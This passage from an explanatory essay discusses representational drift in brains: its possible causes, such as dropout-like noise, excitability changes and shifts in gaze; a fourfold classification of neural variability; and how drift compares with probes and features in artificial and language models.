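A fixed read-out therefore keeps much of the task information if it is fitted to data from many days. It also did better on the real data than on simulated data in which the activity drifted at random, so the drift in the real brains was partly constrained. But some of the drift affected the directions that carry information about behaviour, and the brain would probably have to compensate for that part. The many-day weights show only that a good read-out exists, because the researchers found them using data from all the days at once, and a mouse can't learn from future activity.

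These results are a clear counterexample to the idea that a representation must stay the same to be useful. They also show why a frozen probe can mislead. If Rule and colleagues had tested only one day's weights, they might have concluded that the information about position was fading.

### What causes the drift?

Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, compared drift in mice with the effects of adding noise to artificial networks. One of their two data sets came from 73 mice that watched the same 30-second film ten times in each of three sessions, held at least a day apart. A classifier identified with 68% accuracy which of two sessions a response in the visual cortex came from, but did no better than chance at telling the first half of a session from the second. The change between sessions was therefore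 more than ordinary variation between viewings.

The drift mostly followed the directions in which responses already varied most, and the most active neurons tended to become less active later. Classifiers trained to distinguish responses to different stimuli still lost little or no accuracy across days. Aitken and colleagues then kept training artificial image networks while adding different kinds of noise. Only dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units or weights during training, reproduced these features of the drift. Engineers use dropout because it discourages a network from relying too heavily on a few units, so Aitken and colleagues suggest that drift might benefit the brain in a similar way.

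Other mechanisms can produce drift too, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated a network of 2,592 neurons whose connections never changed, varying only how easily each neuron fired from day to day. When one neuron became less excitable, it inhibited its neighbours less, and their preferred stimuli shifted towards its own. Neurons dropped in and out of the code at about the rate seen in experiments. Decoders fitted to one day failed on later days, but a decoder trained on many days worked almost as well as possible.

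So a network with changing weights and one with fixed weights can both look like the drifting brain. Haimerl and Machens propose a way to distinguish them. A neuron's preferred stimulus can move only a limited distance from where it began if the connections are fixed, but it can eventually end up anywhere if they wander. They report that the movement in motor cortex data is limited, which is some evidence for their account in that area.

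*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) raises the possibility that some drift begins outside the brain. The researchers tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. When a photograph was repeated, people looked at it slightly differently, and the difference grew with the time between sessions. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less, and gave the results to an artificial vision network with frozen weights. The network's activations also grew more different with the time between sessions, in all four of its main stages.

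Only the network's input had changed. An experimenter who showed someone the same photograph each week and ignored eye movements might have attributed a similar change in the brain to rewiring. Yuan and colleagues showed that changes in gaze are enough to cause drift-like patterns, but they recorded no brain activity, so they could not measure how much real drift those changes cause. The time between sessions also explained only about 0.1% of the variance in how much gaze differed, a small effect compared with the variation between people and pictures.

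Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. Yuan and colleagues cite work in which accounting for running speed and pupil size reduced the apparent drift in several brain areas. Aitken and colleagues cite an analysis of their film data in which these two factors didn't explain the differences between sessions. Both findings may be right, since the influence of behaviour could depend on the brain area and on whether the comparison covers hours or days.

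### Four kinds of variability

Neuroscientists have also tried to classify variability by what it does. Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016), in *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, were prompted by a familiar nuisance. When they stimulated the same spot on a healthy person's brain 100 times with a magnetic pulse of constant strength, the response of a hand muscle varied with a standard deviation of 16% of its average. Researchers usually average over such differences. Chervyakov and colleagues argue that the right treatment depends on which of four kinds they are dealing with:

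| Kind | What it is | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| False | A response to some factor that the researchers haven't identified | Find the factor and control it |
| Harmful | Noise that limits how precisely the brain can repeat a response | Model it as random |
| Neutral | Different activity with the same effect, like synonyms in a language | Allow for several codes when decoding |
| Useful | Variation that the brain generates and regulates to help it learn | Study how it arises and what it does |

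There is good evidence for the neutral kind. Researchers simulated a small circuit that controls a lobster's stomach and tried more than 20 million combinations of settings. About 2% produced a rhythm they couldn't distinguish from the real one, so several hundred thousand different circuits could do the same job.

The evidence that some variability is useful is less direct. As young songbirds learn to sing, activity in a brain area that controls song becomes less variable, and in adults it is highly regular. Researchers switched off other areas and found one that generates the early variability. Because the brain has a source of variation and relies on it less as learning proceeds, it probably benefits from the variation, but these findings don't prove this. Chervyakov and colleagues interpret useful variability through neural Darwinism, a theory that goes well beyond the songbird evidence.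 Gerald Edelman, who proposed it, argued that the brain selects among varying groups of neurons much as evolution selects among organisms.

Drift shows how hard the classification is to apply, because it could belong to all four kinds at once. Changes caused by unnoticed eye movements would be false variability. Changes that leave a read-out's result the same would be neutral, and those that degrade it would be harmful unless the brain compensates. If drift works like dropout, some of it is useful too. Researchers can't tell which kind a change is from the recordings alone, so they need an experiment on its cause or its effects to classify it.

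### Where the comparison with artificial networks breaks down

Some of the uncertainty about drift exists because researchers can record only a small part of a brain. Rule and colleagues could use only neurons they identified with confidence on every day of the analysis, which left 136 in one mouse and 166 in another. The brain area contains many more, and their calculations suggested that a larger sample would improve the read-out. When information seems to disappear from a recording, it may have moved to neurons that weren't recorded. An interpretability researcher with access to a model's weights can record every unit, so information can't move to unrecorded ones.

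Researchers can also hold an artificial network fixed, which they cannot do with a mouse's brain. They can then rule out changes in the model and look for the cause in the input or in their own tools. They can also alter one copy of the model and keep another as a control. This makes false variability much easier to eliminate, so researchers have less excuse for leaving it in a published result.

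Several things that look like drift in a language model differ from drift in a brain. Neuroscientists repeat the same stimulus over days and find that the neural response changes while behaviour stays the same. In a long conversation with a model, the input changes with every message, and the model's answers often change too. Two models trained with different seeds are more like two animals than like one animal on two days. The closest counterpart to drift in a brain is a model that its developers keep training, because its weights change while many of its answers stay the same.

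Drift also poses a different practical problem in brains than in language models. When a brain's representations drift, other areas must still be able to read them, so neuroscientists ask how those areas do so. In a frozen language model, both the layers that produce a representation and the later layers that read it are fixed. If a researcher's probe fails after an update, the model may still work well, because training adjusted the later layers along with the representation but did not adjust the probe.

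When several true features lie in one plane, researchers can't tell which of several dictionaries is right by recording more activations, even with complete access to the model. They need either a different kind of evidence, such as how the model responds to interventions, or a claim that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.
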